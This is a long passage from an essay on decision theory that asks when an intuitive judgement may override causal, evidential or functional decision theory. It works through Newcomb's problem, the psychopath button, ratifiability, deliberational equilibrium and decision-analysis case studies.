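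Some critics of FDT object that it is about which procedure serves a person best, whereas CDT and EDT assess acts, so comparing all three mixes two subjects. FDT's defenders reply that they too are proposing a standard, which specifies which choice goes with which situation and leaves open the steps that produce it.

This distinction affects whether an override can be justified. Someone who treats a theory purely as a procedure can easily justify setting it aside by showing that it would fail to meet her standard. If she instead accepts the theory as her standard, then once she has checked her numbers and her description of the problem, she must count the recommended act as the rational one and her override as a mistake. People who want to be free to override therefore tend to deny that any formal theory is such a standard. They treat it as a tool, and must then explain what the tool is for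 and how anyone can tell that it has failed.

### Giving up rules that lose

Yudkowsky stated the tool view bluntly in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (31 January 2008). He argued that rational agents should win, and that someone whose "ritual of cognition" keeps producing bad results should change the ritual. He therefore rejected the complaint, often made by two-boxers, that they choose rationally and the problem punishes them for it. He understood why people want more than verbal arguments for one-boxing, and he had set out to develop coherent mathematics that supports one-boxing without leading to absurd choices in other problems.

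This advice allows less overriding than it might seem to. Someone who changes a ritual adopts a new rule and follows it, like the traveller who gave up expected utility for a rule about worst outcomes. The advice also applies only to rules that fail consistently, and a few failures may be bad luck. If a traveller's train has a 95% chance of getting her to the airport in time on each trip, she still has about a 1 in 13 chance of missing three or more flights in twenty.

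A forum post, *Decision theories as heuristics*, suggests keeping several rules and matching them to situations. CDT might be the best procedure when the situation contains no other agents, or only agents simple enough to model well. When the other agents are too complex to model, *updateless decision theory* (a relative of FDT that picks a whole policy as if no observations had come in yet) might do better. The post also considers how much detail and computation each rule needs. It offers these pairings as hypotheses. Even if they are right, a person using them has to judge, without help from the rules, which kind of situation she faces before she can apply any of them.

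### Models that start a conversation

Decision analysts, who use formal models to help clients make hard choices, have long used the theory as a tool. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, recall that in the 1950s people hoped the theory would supply the right answer in practically all managerial situations. Most managers now rarely use it explicitly. Gilboa and his co-authors propose keeping it as a framework for a conversation between a decision maker and a theorist, and they use imaginary conversations to show how the theorist's authority varies with the problem.

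A sales manager has to assign 12 salespeople to 12 new territories and wants to keep travel and relocation costs down. There are just over 479 million possible assignments. He sends a decision theorist 144 cost estimates, one for each pairing of salesperson and territory. An algorithm finds the cheapest assignment, and no further discussion is needed. If he feels that he has a better idea, she should politely explain that he is wrong.

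When a fund manager feels like buying a stock, the theorist can't calculate the best purchase because she doesn't know what the market will do. Instead, she works out what he would have to believe about future prices for this purchase to be the best one. He may be comfortable with those beliefs, or find them so extreme that he drops the plan.

The theorist has the least authority in a conversation about whether Facebook should buy Instagram. The executive can't state a single goal and won't put probabilities on the possible futures. He thinks it would be paranoid to use a rule that guards against the worst case, and he doubts that he could list the scenarios. The theorist finally offers a model that uses only past cases and their similarity to the present one. She leaves the choice of model to him, because he should like the reasoning as well as the decision.

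A client who rejects a model's output may be making a mistake by his own stated goal, as the sales manager does, or telling the theorist something about what he wants, as the executive does when he rejects the worst-case rule. Gilboa and colleagues invented these conversations and report no trials of whether such talks improve decisions.

In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, Brown (2012) draws on some 50 years of advising clients. He thinks an ideal decision would conform to decision theory, but that a model usually isn't the best way to reach one, because it contains only some of what its user knows and cares about. In 1961 he advised a vice-president of Stanley Tools to put a new European headquarters in southern Germany, using a model that covered the economic criteria the vice-president had specified. The vice-president chose Geneva, which had an international school for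 his children. For him personally, this choice corrected an omission in the model. But the company was paying for the advice, and from its point of view he may have ignored a sound recommendation.

In 1989, when Brown was 55, he had to choose between replacing his arthritic hip at once and waiting ten years or so. He was inclined to operate, but his surgeon advised waiting. Brown turned the disagreement into an exercise for a middle-school class, using the surgeon's judgement of the facts and Brown's own values. In one possible set of numbers, the chance of a second operation is 40%, and the value of operating is 50 if he needs the second operation and 90 if he doesn't. The expected value of operating is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, compared with 60 for waiting. Most of the students voted to operate, and the surgeon came to agree. Two months after the operation, Brown went to a high-impact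 aerobics class that dislodged the new hip, and 20 years later he still limped.

He had been confident that he would avoid jolting the hip, so one of his inputs was wrong, but the error probably didn't change the recommendation. He put the chance of a second operation at 50% if he jolted the hip. Operating still has a value of 70 at that chance, and on these values waiting is better only if the chance is above 75%. A bad outcome can therefore follow from a flawed estimate without showing that the decision was wrong.

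An absurd recommendation can reveal that a model has left something out. Brown imagines a man who defends two murders with a calculation. At the $20 million that environmental regulators assign to a life, the murders cost society $40 million, but his trial gave 100 million television viewers $10 worth of entertainment each, for a gain of $1 billion. The calculation omits, among other things, the precedent of condoning murder. Brown suspects that many people would notice the gap only because the conclusion is ridiculous, and that they may miss similar gaps in less obvious cases. Sometimes, though, the recommendation looks bad because the client's values are bad. One of Brown's students was deciding whether to deal drugs. He wanted to get rich fast and didn't care whose lives he ruined, and given those values, the model's recommendation was to deal.

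Brown recommends judging a question in several ways, including by intuition, and then reconciling the answers. In 1984 Lawrence Phillips, another decision analyst, proposed a test for when to stop revising a model. He calls a model *requisite* when it is sufficient to resolve the problem. The analyst and the client treat any unease about the results as a reason to look for what the model lacks, and they keep revising it until no new intuitions come up. Phillips's test works as long as the unease eventually leads to a revision or fades. It is little help to the last of the five travellers, who has searched, found nothing to revise and still wants the taxi.

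### Theories as idealised models

A theory can also be a tool in the way that a physicist's model of a frictionless slope is. The philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Joe Roussos have both treated formal theories of rationality as idealised models, which leave things out on purpose and can be good within a certain range even if they give wrong answers beyond it. On this view, a foolish recommendation in a strange case needn't refute the theory or bind anyone, because the case may lie outside the theory's range.

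The defence works only if people can say where the theory applies before they see its verdict. A physicist can say in advance that ignoring friction will cause a smaller error on ice than on gravel. Someone who excludes a case because she dislikes the theory's advice has learnt nothing about where the theory applies.

One attempt to mark it out in advance concerns dealings with other people. The forum post *"Do X because decision theory" ~= "Do X because bayes theorem"* compares decision theory in social life to physics in a knife fight. It argues that the theory is too low-level to help, because people act on partial information, on background beliefs about what others are like and on signals that they read by instinct. Applying the mathematics means simplifying all this so much that the answer is worth little. The writer had used decision theory explicitly only once to do something he couldn't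 otherwise justify, while negotiating an important business deal. The stakes were high enough that a 10% better strategy was worth the work. He had time to analyse each document with a lawyer, software to turn vague probabilities into estimates, and a competent counterparty he knew little about. Even then, he estimated that the theory contributed only about 10% to his decisions. When he felt strongly that the theoretically correct move would make him look silly, he generally followed that intuition.

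This is one person's account of one deal, and he doesn't report how it turned out. But he names conditions that a person can check before calculating anything, such as stakes, time and lack of personal knowledge, so his limits on using the theory don't depend on whether he likes its answer. His comparison with a knife fight also leaves the theory intact as a standard, because the laws of physics still hold during the fight even though the fighter can't use them in time.

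Other critics reject formal theory altogether. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman answers them in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025). Some say that nobody can agree on what a good outcome would be. Hullman replies that they should then stop judging decisions as good or bad, yet they usually keep doing so. Anyone who evaluates a decision assumes some decision problem, and the formal analyst differs only in writing hers down. If she isn't sure of the values, she can try several sets and compare the results. One of Hullman's readers had modelled salmon fisheries in British Columbia, and someone at a meeting told him that his work was worthless because nobody could measure the fish populations. He agreed that his estimates varied widely, but said that his critic, without a model, was making even more guesses.

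Hullman's reply answers people who want no theory at all, but not someone who writes down her problem, does the calculation and then decides not to follow the result. Another reader of Hullman's post gave a reason to keep that option open, which applies even if the formula chooses better than people do. He wanted people who make a hard choice to feel responsible for those it harms, and he thought they lose this feeling when they automate the choice.

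### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Yudkowsky's advice to drop losing rules assumes that one can recognise a loss, but in Newcomb's problem the two sides disagree about whether there has been one. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version by James Joyce without boxes. On Monday, a rich psychologist who is good at predicting you stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. The Friday before, he put $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Refusing does nothing to put money in the account. Yet most people who refuse have a million in the bank, so they can ask "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" of those who accept.

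David Lewis took the taunt as the title of an article in 1981. He answered that the two-boxers never had the chance of a million, because by the time they chose there was no million to be had. Joyce's answer in 1999 was much the same. The woman who accepts the $1,000 should compare her result with what she would have had by refusing, which is $1,000 less. With the original boxes, a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and a thousand people of each kind, the results look like this:

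| | 1,000 one-boxers | 1,000 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average, but two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in each row. Causalists compare the payoffs within each row, because a person's choice can't move her from one row to the other. Evidentialists compare the averages, because a person doesn't know which row she is in and her choice is excellent evidence about it.

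Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* reports another reply from two-boxers, that one-boxers get their money for behaving irrationally. Greene points out that this isn't quite true, because the predictor rewards people for a predicted choice, whatever their reasons and whether or not the choice is rational. He thinks that people who judge acts by their effects should accept that rational people end up worse off here. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts this for the version with transparent boxes. It calls taking both boxes rational, and agrees that most people who do so leave with $1,000, while almost everyone who irrationally takes one leaves with $1 million.

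Greene treats the dispute as a question of what an experiment should vary. A drug trial varies the treatment and controls for other influences. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing does better by $1,000. If she varies the theory that people decide by and lets the predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing do better by $979,000. Greene prefers to vary the theory. He thinks it would be odd if being rational left people worse off once their abilities, beliefs and luck were equal.

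Greene's test doesn't favour EDT. When the boxes are transparent, EDT's followers do as badly as causalists. In the smoking lesion case, they give up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. FDT does well on all three problems. Greene also requires the trial to be fair, which means that it can't reward people simply for following a particular theory. If a predictor paid people just for being evidentialists, their wealth wouldn't show that EDT is the better theory.

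Varying the theory doesn't settle whom to compare. In a case Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, a homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. EDT recommends paying because paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites, even though it doesn't affect whether she has them.

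Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. A homeowner who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. Across all homeowners, refusers are $990 better off. But among those who receive the letter, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000, so an evidentialist who receives it can use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against refusing. Both comparisons are accurate. Choosing between them requires deciding whether to judge a rule by its results for everyone who uses it or only for those who have received the same evidence, and the theories disagree partly about that.

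Ian Wells argued in 2019 that evidentialists end up poorer than causalists in a case where both have the same opportunities, so that the causalists' complaint about Newcomb's problem wouldn't apply. Arif Ahmed replied that Wells hadn't described a decision problem in which this is true. Such a dispute is about what counts as the same opportunity, and more data on who ended up rich wouldn't settle it.

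In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that no sense of "winning" gives much guidance on its own. Many procedures avoid the sure losses that exploitation arguments warn against. In the long run, a rule might come to do as well as possible over enough attempts, but such guarantees assume that the reasoner can see her results and always try again, which isn't true when a choice comes only once or a mistake is permanent.

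A good track record is a reason to trust a method only if one has a reason to expect it to continue. We might trust gut feelings about people's characters and distrust them about the stock market, because we have a rough idea of why they would work for one and not for the other. That idea is a belief about causes, and Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that it can't rest on track records alone. At some point one needs a principle such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. One might also say that a rule wins when it gives the advice that already seemed right, but this judges the rule by intuitions about cases rather than by its performance.

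This weakens Yudkowsky's advice more in some cases than in others. All three theories agree that the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday has wasted it, so he can conclude that he needs to change how he decides, even if he doesn't yet know which theory is correct. The two-boxer can't conclude this without knowing which theory is correct, because the theories disagree about whether she has lost anything.

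### A rule that always gives way

Even a reasoner who can recognise bad results faces a second difficulty. If she follows her theory when it agrees with her judgement and follows her judgement when it doesn't, she always does what her judgement favours. She would act the same way without the theory.

Philosophers know the problem from arguments about moral and legal rules. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, objected to keeping a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good, and called this *rule worship*. Frederick Schauer, who wrote about rules in law, stressed instead that a rule makes a difference only if people sometimes obey it when they would act differently if they considered only its purpose. A speed limit, for example, exists for safety. If a driver may ignore it whenever she judges a higher speed safe, she is really following the instruction "drive safely", and the posted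 limit has no effect.

Smart's complaint about rule worship depends on having a standard behind the rule, by which one can tell that breaking the rule does more good. A utilitarian has such a standard, and so does a person who uses expected utility as a rough procedure for getting what she wants. But someone whose theory is her standard has no further standard to appeal to, so she can't defend breaking it by calling obedience rule worship.

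A decision theory can change what people do even if they always make the final decision themselves. It can guide them when they have no judgement of their own, and the negotiator found it most useful in such cases. It can also lead them to revise a judgement, as when the fund manager gives up his instinct because he sees what he would have to believe to defend it. The charge that the theory does nothing assumes that the person using it has a judgement about every case and that the theory never changes it, but both assumptions are often false.

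The charge does succeed against someone who computes, feels inclined to do otherwise, and follows that inclination without any change of mind. The last traveller comes close to this. If she takes a taxi whenever she feels like one, her figures of 95 and 89 have no influence on how she gets to the airport. To escape the charge, she needs some limit on when her judgement may override the calculation, and that limit must depend on something other than how strongly she feels inclined.

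### Fuller models defeat simpler ones

Loui offers such a limit in *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), a work that dates from about 1989. He treats each analysis of a decision as a *defeasible* argument for an act, meaning that it justifies the act unless a better argument comes along. One analysis defeats another if it reaches a different conclusion and takes into account everything the other does and more.

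His example is whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car. The economy car is worth 2 to him, and there is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, so he should rent it. Then he remembers that the chairman will be displeased, which reduces the values to 8 and −4 and the expected utility to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8. The second argument includes everything in the first and adds the chairman's displeasure, so it defeats the first, and he should take the economy car.

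The numbers rest on default assumptions, which the decision-maker can also override for stated reasons. Normally one adds the separate contributions of different facts. If smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, the default value of having both is −70. But if someone knows that the two together come to only −60, this more specific information replaces the sum.

A conclusion that has been defeated can later be restored. In an abstract example of Loui's, one act is worth 3 and a second is worth 1, which supports choosing the first. A third act then appears to be worth 5, which defeats that conclusion. On closer examination, the third act has a further property that lowers its value to 2, so the first act is best after all. Someone arguing for the first act didn't have to foresee the objection and include a reply in the original analysis.

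Leonard Savage, who put expected utility theory into its classic form, worried about how much detail a model needs. On Loui's account, he fell back on an ideal in which whatever the model leaves out is already implicit in it, so that making it explicit can't change the choice. Loui says that adding detail can change the choice, and that people should expect this. A reasoner may commit to one act and then find that further thought would have recommended another, and taking both acts could guarantee a loss. Loui thinks this does no harm, because nobody who has committed to the first act would also take the second.

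He also has to say when to stop adding considerations. One could calculate whether more thought is worth the time, then whether that calculation is worth the time, and so on. Loui imagines telephoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from San Francisco airport for help with the car. If Loui asked which considerations are important enough to include, Raiffa could propose a model of what is lost by leaving things out, or suggest that they start with whatever comes to mind and improve the model later. Loui prefers the second answer. When time runs out, the reasoner does whatever the best argument so far supports. If two arguments conflict and neither includes the other, he may have to fall back on his inclination.

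Loui's rule answers the charge that a theory which can be overridden never constrains anyone's decision. Under the rule, a feeling that the advice is bad doesn't defeat an analysis. The feeling can prompt a search for what the analysis left out, and a fuller analysis that includes what the search finds can defeat the first. The traveller may set aside the figure of 95 only if she can point to the engineering works or the hour of fretting.

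A reasoner can still cheat by choosing when to stop, even if every step obeys the rule that fuller models defeat simpler ones. If Loui wants the Alfa, he can stop at 3.4 and never think of the chairman, or he can go on past 0.8 and look for pleasant considerations until the Alfa wins again. He could guard against this by setting a time limit before he sees any totals. Loui leaves open how best to control the search, and he expects people to work out good strategies for it ahead of time. His rule may also favor the worse model, because a fuller model defeats a simpler one even when the number for the new consideration is a wild guess.

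The rule also makes overriding, in the strict sense, almost unnecessary, because a reasoner who moves to a fuller model still follows the theory's recommendation for that model. Moving to a fuller model is the right response when a bad recommendation comes from an omission. But the buyer of boxes has omitted nothing, and CDT will still recommend buying a box however much he adds about himself or the seller.

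## Theories that check their own recommendations

Loui's fuller models add facts about the world, such as the chairman's displeasure. A reasoner can also add a fact about himself, which is the act he is leaning towards. Several philosophers argue that he must include this fact to apply CDT properly, and so must ask whether the theory's advice would still hold once he had accepted it. This check is part of the theory, so it isn't a monitor, and a reasoner who changes his mind because of it isn't overriding the theory.

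### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published several intended counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather not die. Refraining is worth 0 to him, and pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. He is confident that he isn't one, but he also thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) sets the chance that Paul is a psychopath at 0.9 if he presses, 0 if he refrains, and 0.01 overall before he begins to deliberate.

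Pressing the button wouldn't make Paul a psychopath, so CDT uses the overall chance that he is one. Pressing is then worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, and CDT recommends it. EDT uses the chance that he is a psychopath given that he presses, which makes pressing worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, so it recommends refraining. Egan reported that he and the people he asked found pressing clearly irrational. He explained this with the principle that it is irrational to choose the option one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, disputes that the case raises a new problem for CDT, arguing that anyone still content with CDT after considering Newcomb's problem should be content with it here too.

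Unlike Paul, a two-boxer who becomes sure that she will take both boxes still prefers to take both. If Paul becomes sure that he will press, he should raise the probability that he is a psychopath to 0.9. CDT's expected value for pressing is then −89, so CDT recommends refraining. If he then becomes sure that he will refrain, the probability falls to 0, pressing is worth 10, and CDT recommends pressing again.

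Paul's starting beliefs were already odd. An overall chance of 0.01 fits the other two figures only if he thinks he has about a 1% chance of pressing. So if he accepts CDT and can work out what it recommends, he believes that pressing is the rational act but is about 99% sure that he won't do it. Schwarz concludes in *CDT for reflective agents* that a follower of CDT could be in Egan's scenario only if he believed himself to be irrational.

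### Ratifiable acts

An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once one supposes that one has decided on it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and he gave it a central place in the 1983 edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. Stated for CDT, an act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

Σ P(S given a decision to do A) × U(A and S) ≥ Σ P(S given a decision to do A) × U(B and S)

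The agent supposes that she has settled on A, works out what the world is then probably like, and asks whether B would do better in that world. She uses the same probabilities to evaluate A and B, whereas EDT would use a different set for B.

In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take only the opaque box is 99% sure that it is full. They value taking it alone at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $991,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because someone who has decided on it values taking both boxes at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000. Paul has no ratifiable act. If he has decided to press, he prefers refraining by 89, and if he has decided to refrain, he prefers pressing by 10.

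Jeffrey, an evidentialist, hoped that this sort of reflection would let EDT agree with CDT. Huttegger (2023) traces the argument's development in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. In the smoking lesion case, a woman who has already noticed that she loves smoking learns nothing more about her lesion by lighting a cigarette, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to abstain. Ellery Eells generalised this by arguing that whatever makes a rational agent's choice predictable must work through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows those, her choice is no further evidence.

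Brian Skyrms found a gap in the argument. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice stops being evidence about the box's contents only as she becomes certain of what she will do. While she is undecided, one-boxing is still strong evidence of a full box, so under EDT she leans towards one-boxing. As she grows surer, that evidence weakens. When one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by only one in a thousand, the extra $1,000 from two-boxing exactly balances it, and her deliberation settles there, with her nearly certain to take one box. Huttegger describes other plausible models of deliberation in which EDT leads to two-boxing, but he doesn't claim that they reconcile the theories in every case.

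### Deliberating to a point of balance

Skyrms's 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* treats a decision as a process. When Paul sees that pressing looks better, he doesn't at once become certain that he will press. Instead he goes through these steps:

1. He estimates how likely he is to do each act.
2. He uses those estimates to work out how likely each state of the world is.
3. He calculates the value of each act by CDT, and averages these values by how likely he is to do each act. The average is the value of the *status quo*, his present state of indecision.
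4. He raises his estimate for acts that beat the status quo, lowers it for the others, and returns to step 2.

He stops when step 4 no longer changes anything. If x is the chance that he presses, the chance that he is a psychopath is 0.9x, and pressing is worth −100 × 0.9x + 10 × (1 − 0.9x) = 10 − 99x.

| Chance that Paul presses | Chance that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
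| 0.011 | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5.05 |
| 0.101 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | −9.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

Pressing and refraining are equally good when x is 10/99, or about 0.10, which makes the chance that Paul is a psychopath 1/11. (Arntzenius prints 10/110 and 9/110, but his own inputs give 10/99 and 1/11.) Below that point Paul becomes more inclined to press, and above it less. If he adjusts in large steps, he may swing back and forth, but smaller and smaller steps will bring him to that point.

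A wide range of problems have at least one balance point. Arntzenius proves this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, assuming that there are finitely many acts and states and that small changes in the agent's estimates lead to only small changes in the revised ones. In the two-act case, a balance point exists because the value of pressing falls steadily from 10 to −89 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it must pass through zero.

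Philosophers disagree about why Paul should go through all this. Arntzenius appeals to regret. He proposes, inspired by an Edith Piaf song, that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. At the balance, Paul has no reason to revise his state of mind. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, appeals to evidence instead. He argues that a person has to use any free information that bears on a choice before making it, and Paul's inclination is free information about whether he is a psychopath. Joyce thinks Egan went wrong by making his agents choose before they had used everything they knew.

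Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks CDT needs neither requirement. Its advice depends on the agent's current beliefs, so it recommends that Paul press at the start, refrain once he expects to press, and so on, and each recommendation is right when he gets it. Armendt attributes Egan's intuition to stopping deliberation after one step, for which Egan gives no reason. After that step Paul thinks he is a psychopath, and refraining looks better, but a second step would make pressing look better again.

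Joyce and Armendt differ mainly over people who can't deliberate for long. Reflection takes time and attention, and Joyce's requirement covers only free information. If Paul had one second to act and still held his initial beliefs, Armendt's version of CDT would recommend pressing. The check therefore helps only an agent with the time and self-knowledge to run it.

### Death in Damascus

Trouble like Paul's can arise even without lopsided payoffs or a safe option to fall back on. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published such a case in 1978, in the same paper that introduced CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

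Suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from predictions, and that he will live if the book names the wrong city. The book is right 99% of the time, and survival is worth 100 and death 0.

| The man has decided on | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 1 | 99 |
| Damascus | 99 | 1 |

Neither city is ratifiable. Each has a value of 1 under EDT, so he may choose either. If he deliberates as Skyrms describes, he ends up equally likely to choose either city, and each has a value of 50 under CDT. If the camel ride to Aleppo lowers the value of going there by 10, he ends up about 45% likely to go, and each city is worth 45 to him. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the instability is a feature of such strange situations, not a flaw in CDT. They may be right, but the man still has to choose a city.

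### What happens at the balance

When two acts tie, CDT permits both. Paul may therefore press, which Egan's informants thought irrational. Armendt accepts this and offers a rule of thumb, "just pick", for anyone who recognises an unstable problem of this sort. The rule spares people the difficult calculation of the exact balance, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks pressing is a mistake.

If a thousand people reached Paul's balance and then pressed about as often as they expected to, roughly 101 would press, and about 91 of those would be psychopaths and die. The average result over the whole group would be 0.101 × (−89), or about −9, compared with 0 for a group that always refrained. A causalist instead calculates what would have happened if all thousand had pressed. About 91 would have lost 100 each and the other 909 would have gained 10 each, for a total of almost zero, which is why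 CDT treats the acts as equal. This calculation is accurate, but it describes a group in which everyone presses, whereas in the actual group nearly all those who press are psychopaths.

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, uses this difference to object to Arntzenius. Arntzenius says that Paul should end with a *mixed decision*, which gives pressing a probability of about 0.10 and refraining the rest. The mixture is worth 0 if one averages the values of the two acts, but one can't average them when the event that selects the act is evidence about how the act will turn out. Plommer gives the example of two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. An even bet of $100 that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But if you have to bet "dog" when Tom is a cat and "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose.

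Paul's mixed decision is a bet of this kind, and its real value to him is about −9. At the balance, pressing for certain and refraining for certain are each worth 0 according to CDT, so he has a reason to abandon the mixture. Plommer proves that no mixture is ratifiable in any two-act problem of this type, as long as the chance of each state given each act does not depend on the mixture the agent adopts.

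Mixing fails when Death foresees which city the man will actually be in. If Death could foresee only that the man will toss a coin, and not how it will land, tossing would give the man an even chance of survival. Plommer answers the objection that Paul's case is different because the roll of a die can't reveal whether he is a psychopath. If it couldn't, Plommer argues, pressing would no longer be strong evidence that he is one, which would contradict the description of the case.

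A second difficulty arises when the agent acts. Paul can be 90% sure of refraining while he deliberates, but once he reaches for the button, he can hardly still think he will probably refrain. Pressing then looks terrible, and if he draws back his hand, it looks attractive again. Joyce and Armendt accept that he will have grounds for regret whatever he does, but deny that this makes the act irrational. Plommer agrees, because nobody can be obliged to choose a ratifiable act when there isn't one. But he still thinks it unclear how a person who keeps updating could complete either act.

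Arif Ahmed raised a related worry in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. If Paul is indifferent between the acts, how can he be 90% confident that he will perform a particular one without having given up control over what he does? Schwarz replies that someone with two equally good options can decide on one and expect to take it while remaining indifferent. He also suggests that, in unstable problems, some process below the level of reasons selects the act. Schwarz concedes a lot with this second reply, because it means the theory determines Paul's state of mind but not which act he performs.

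Ahmed also uses a series of choices to argue that a causalist must recommend pressing the button after all. He adds a button B, which does the same as Paul's button but for a small fee, and which anyone might press, psychopath or not. Paul should prefer pressing B to doing nothing. Offered only the two buttons, he should press the original, because psychopaths die either way and he saves the fee. So pressing the original seems better than doing nothing. Schwarz answers that the value of pressing it depends on what else is on offer. When B is the only alternative, Paul expects to press the original and, with a 0.9 chance of being a psychopath, values doing so at −89. When he can refrain, he isn't sure that he will press, and at the balance he values pressing at 0. One can't chain the comparisons, because Paul has different beliefs in each.

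Another of Ahmed's arguments, from his 2014 article *Dicing with Death*, is harder to answer in this way. Suppose the man in Damascus can pay a small fee, worth 1 to him, to let a coin that Death can't predict choose his city. The book names one of the two cities, so by CDT the values of going to Aleppo and going to Damascus always add up to 100, and at least one is 50 or more. Paying for the coin is worth 50 minus the fee, or 49. CDT therefore recommends against paying, both before he reflects and at the balance. Yet half of the people who pay for the coin survive, compared with 1% of those who choose a city themselves. A causalist can say that the book is already written and that the coin doesn't change it. Ahmed takes the case to show that CDT is false.

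### The offer of two boxes again

The same arithmetic traps the buyer of boxes. The seller puts $3 in each $1 box that she predicts he won't buy, and she is right 75% of the time. Suppose that if he buys a box and she is wrong, she predicted he would buy the other one, and that if he buys neither and she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either. His expected gains are then as follows.

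| The buyer has decided to | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of walking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Walk away | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

Each purchase does fail the check, but walking away fails it by a wider margin, because a buyer who has decided to leave thinks that both boxes are probably full. A monitor that applies the check to purchases can protect him only because it doesn't apply it to leaving. Ratifiability applies the check to all three acts and so rules them all out.

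Deliberating until he reaches an equilibrium makes matters worse. At equilibrium, every act he might still choose must be as good as the best one available. Whatever he believes, one of the boxes is worth at least 50 cents more than its price by CDT's calculation, so he can't choose to walk away. He settles on even odds of buying each box, values either purchase at +$0.50, and buys one. He still loses 25 cents on average, and on Monday he still has a reason to pay to avoid the offer.

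Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends the purchase. He requires an act to maximise expected utility at the time of choice, and buying either box fails that test, so the buyer ought to remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer gains 50 cents on average and does better than the evidentialist who walks away, but then the seller isn't 75% accurate about him. Schwarz agrees that if she can foresee it, no act and no state of indecision is stable. He finds it intuitive that walking away is then better than buying, but he can also understand the view that the norms of rationality neither permit nor forbid anything here. Either way, CDT doesn't recommend walking away, so a buyer who leaves does so for some other reason.

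### Which failures the check removes

Paul's initial reason for pressing depended on a belief he would have dropped once he decided to press. An internal check removes mistakes like this, where the agent has left out the evidence his own choice provides. It also helps an evidentialist who already knows from her habits and desires what the act would reveal. In both cases, the theory gave bad advice because its inputs were out of date. In the two-box offer, the buyer's inputs are fully up to date, but CDT still ranks a losing purchase above walking away.

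In some problems the losing act even passes the check. *Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow 2021) describes three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. The agent takes one, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects him to end up with, $100 in the one after that, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Say he has taken A. If he has decided to swap, he expects A to hold the debt and B to be empty, so swapping would cost him $60 and keeping A would cost him $100. If he has decided to keep A, he expects A to be empty and B to hold $100, so swapping would gain him $40 and keeping A would gain him nothing. He prefers to swap either way, so swapping is the only ratifiable act. But if the predictor never errs, everyone who swaps loses $60, while everyone who keeps the first box breaks even.

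Gallow urges caution about blaming CDT for this, and suggests that a series of individually rational choices can end badly. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has given the swapper a worse box from the start. Both replies defend the swap as rational, so neither gives the agent a reason to keep his $60. A causalist who wants to keep the money has to change the rule or let something outside the rule stop him from swapping, and any check he adds will need a standard of its own.

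## When an intuitive verdict may overrule a theory

The most familiar standard for such a check is a *verdict intuition*, which is a person's strong sense, before she applies any theory, of which act is right in a case. Egan's informants had one about the psychopath button. A verdict intuition can prompt a person to recheck her numbers, but if the numbers are correct, it is less clear whether the intuition itself counts against the theory. Leonard Savage once had to decide this about his own choices.

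### Savage changes his mind

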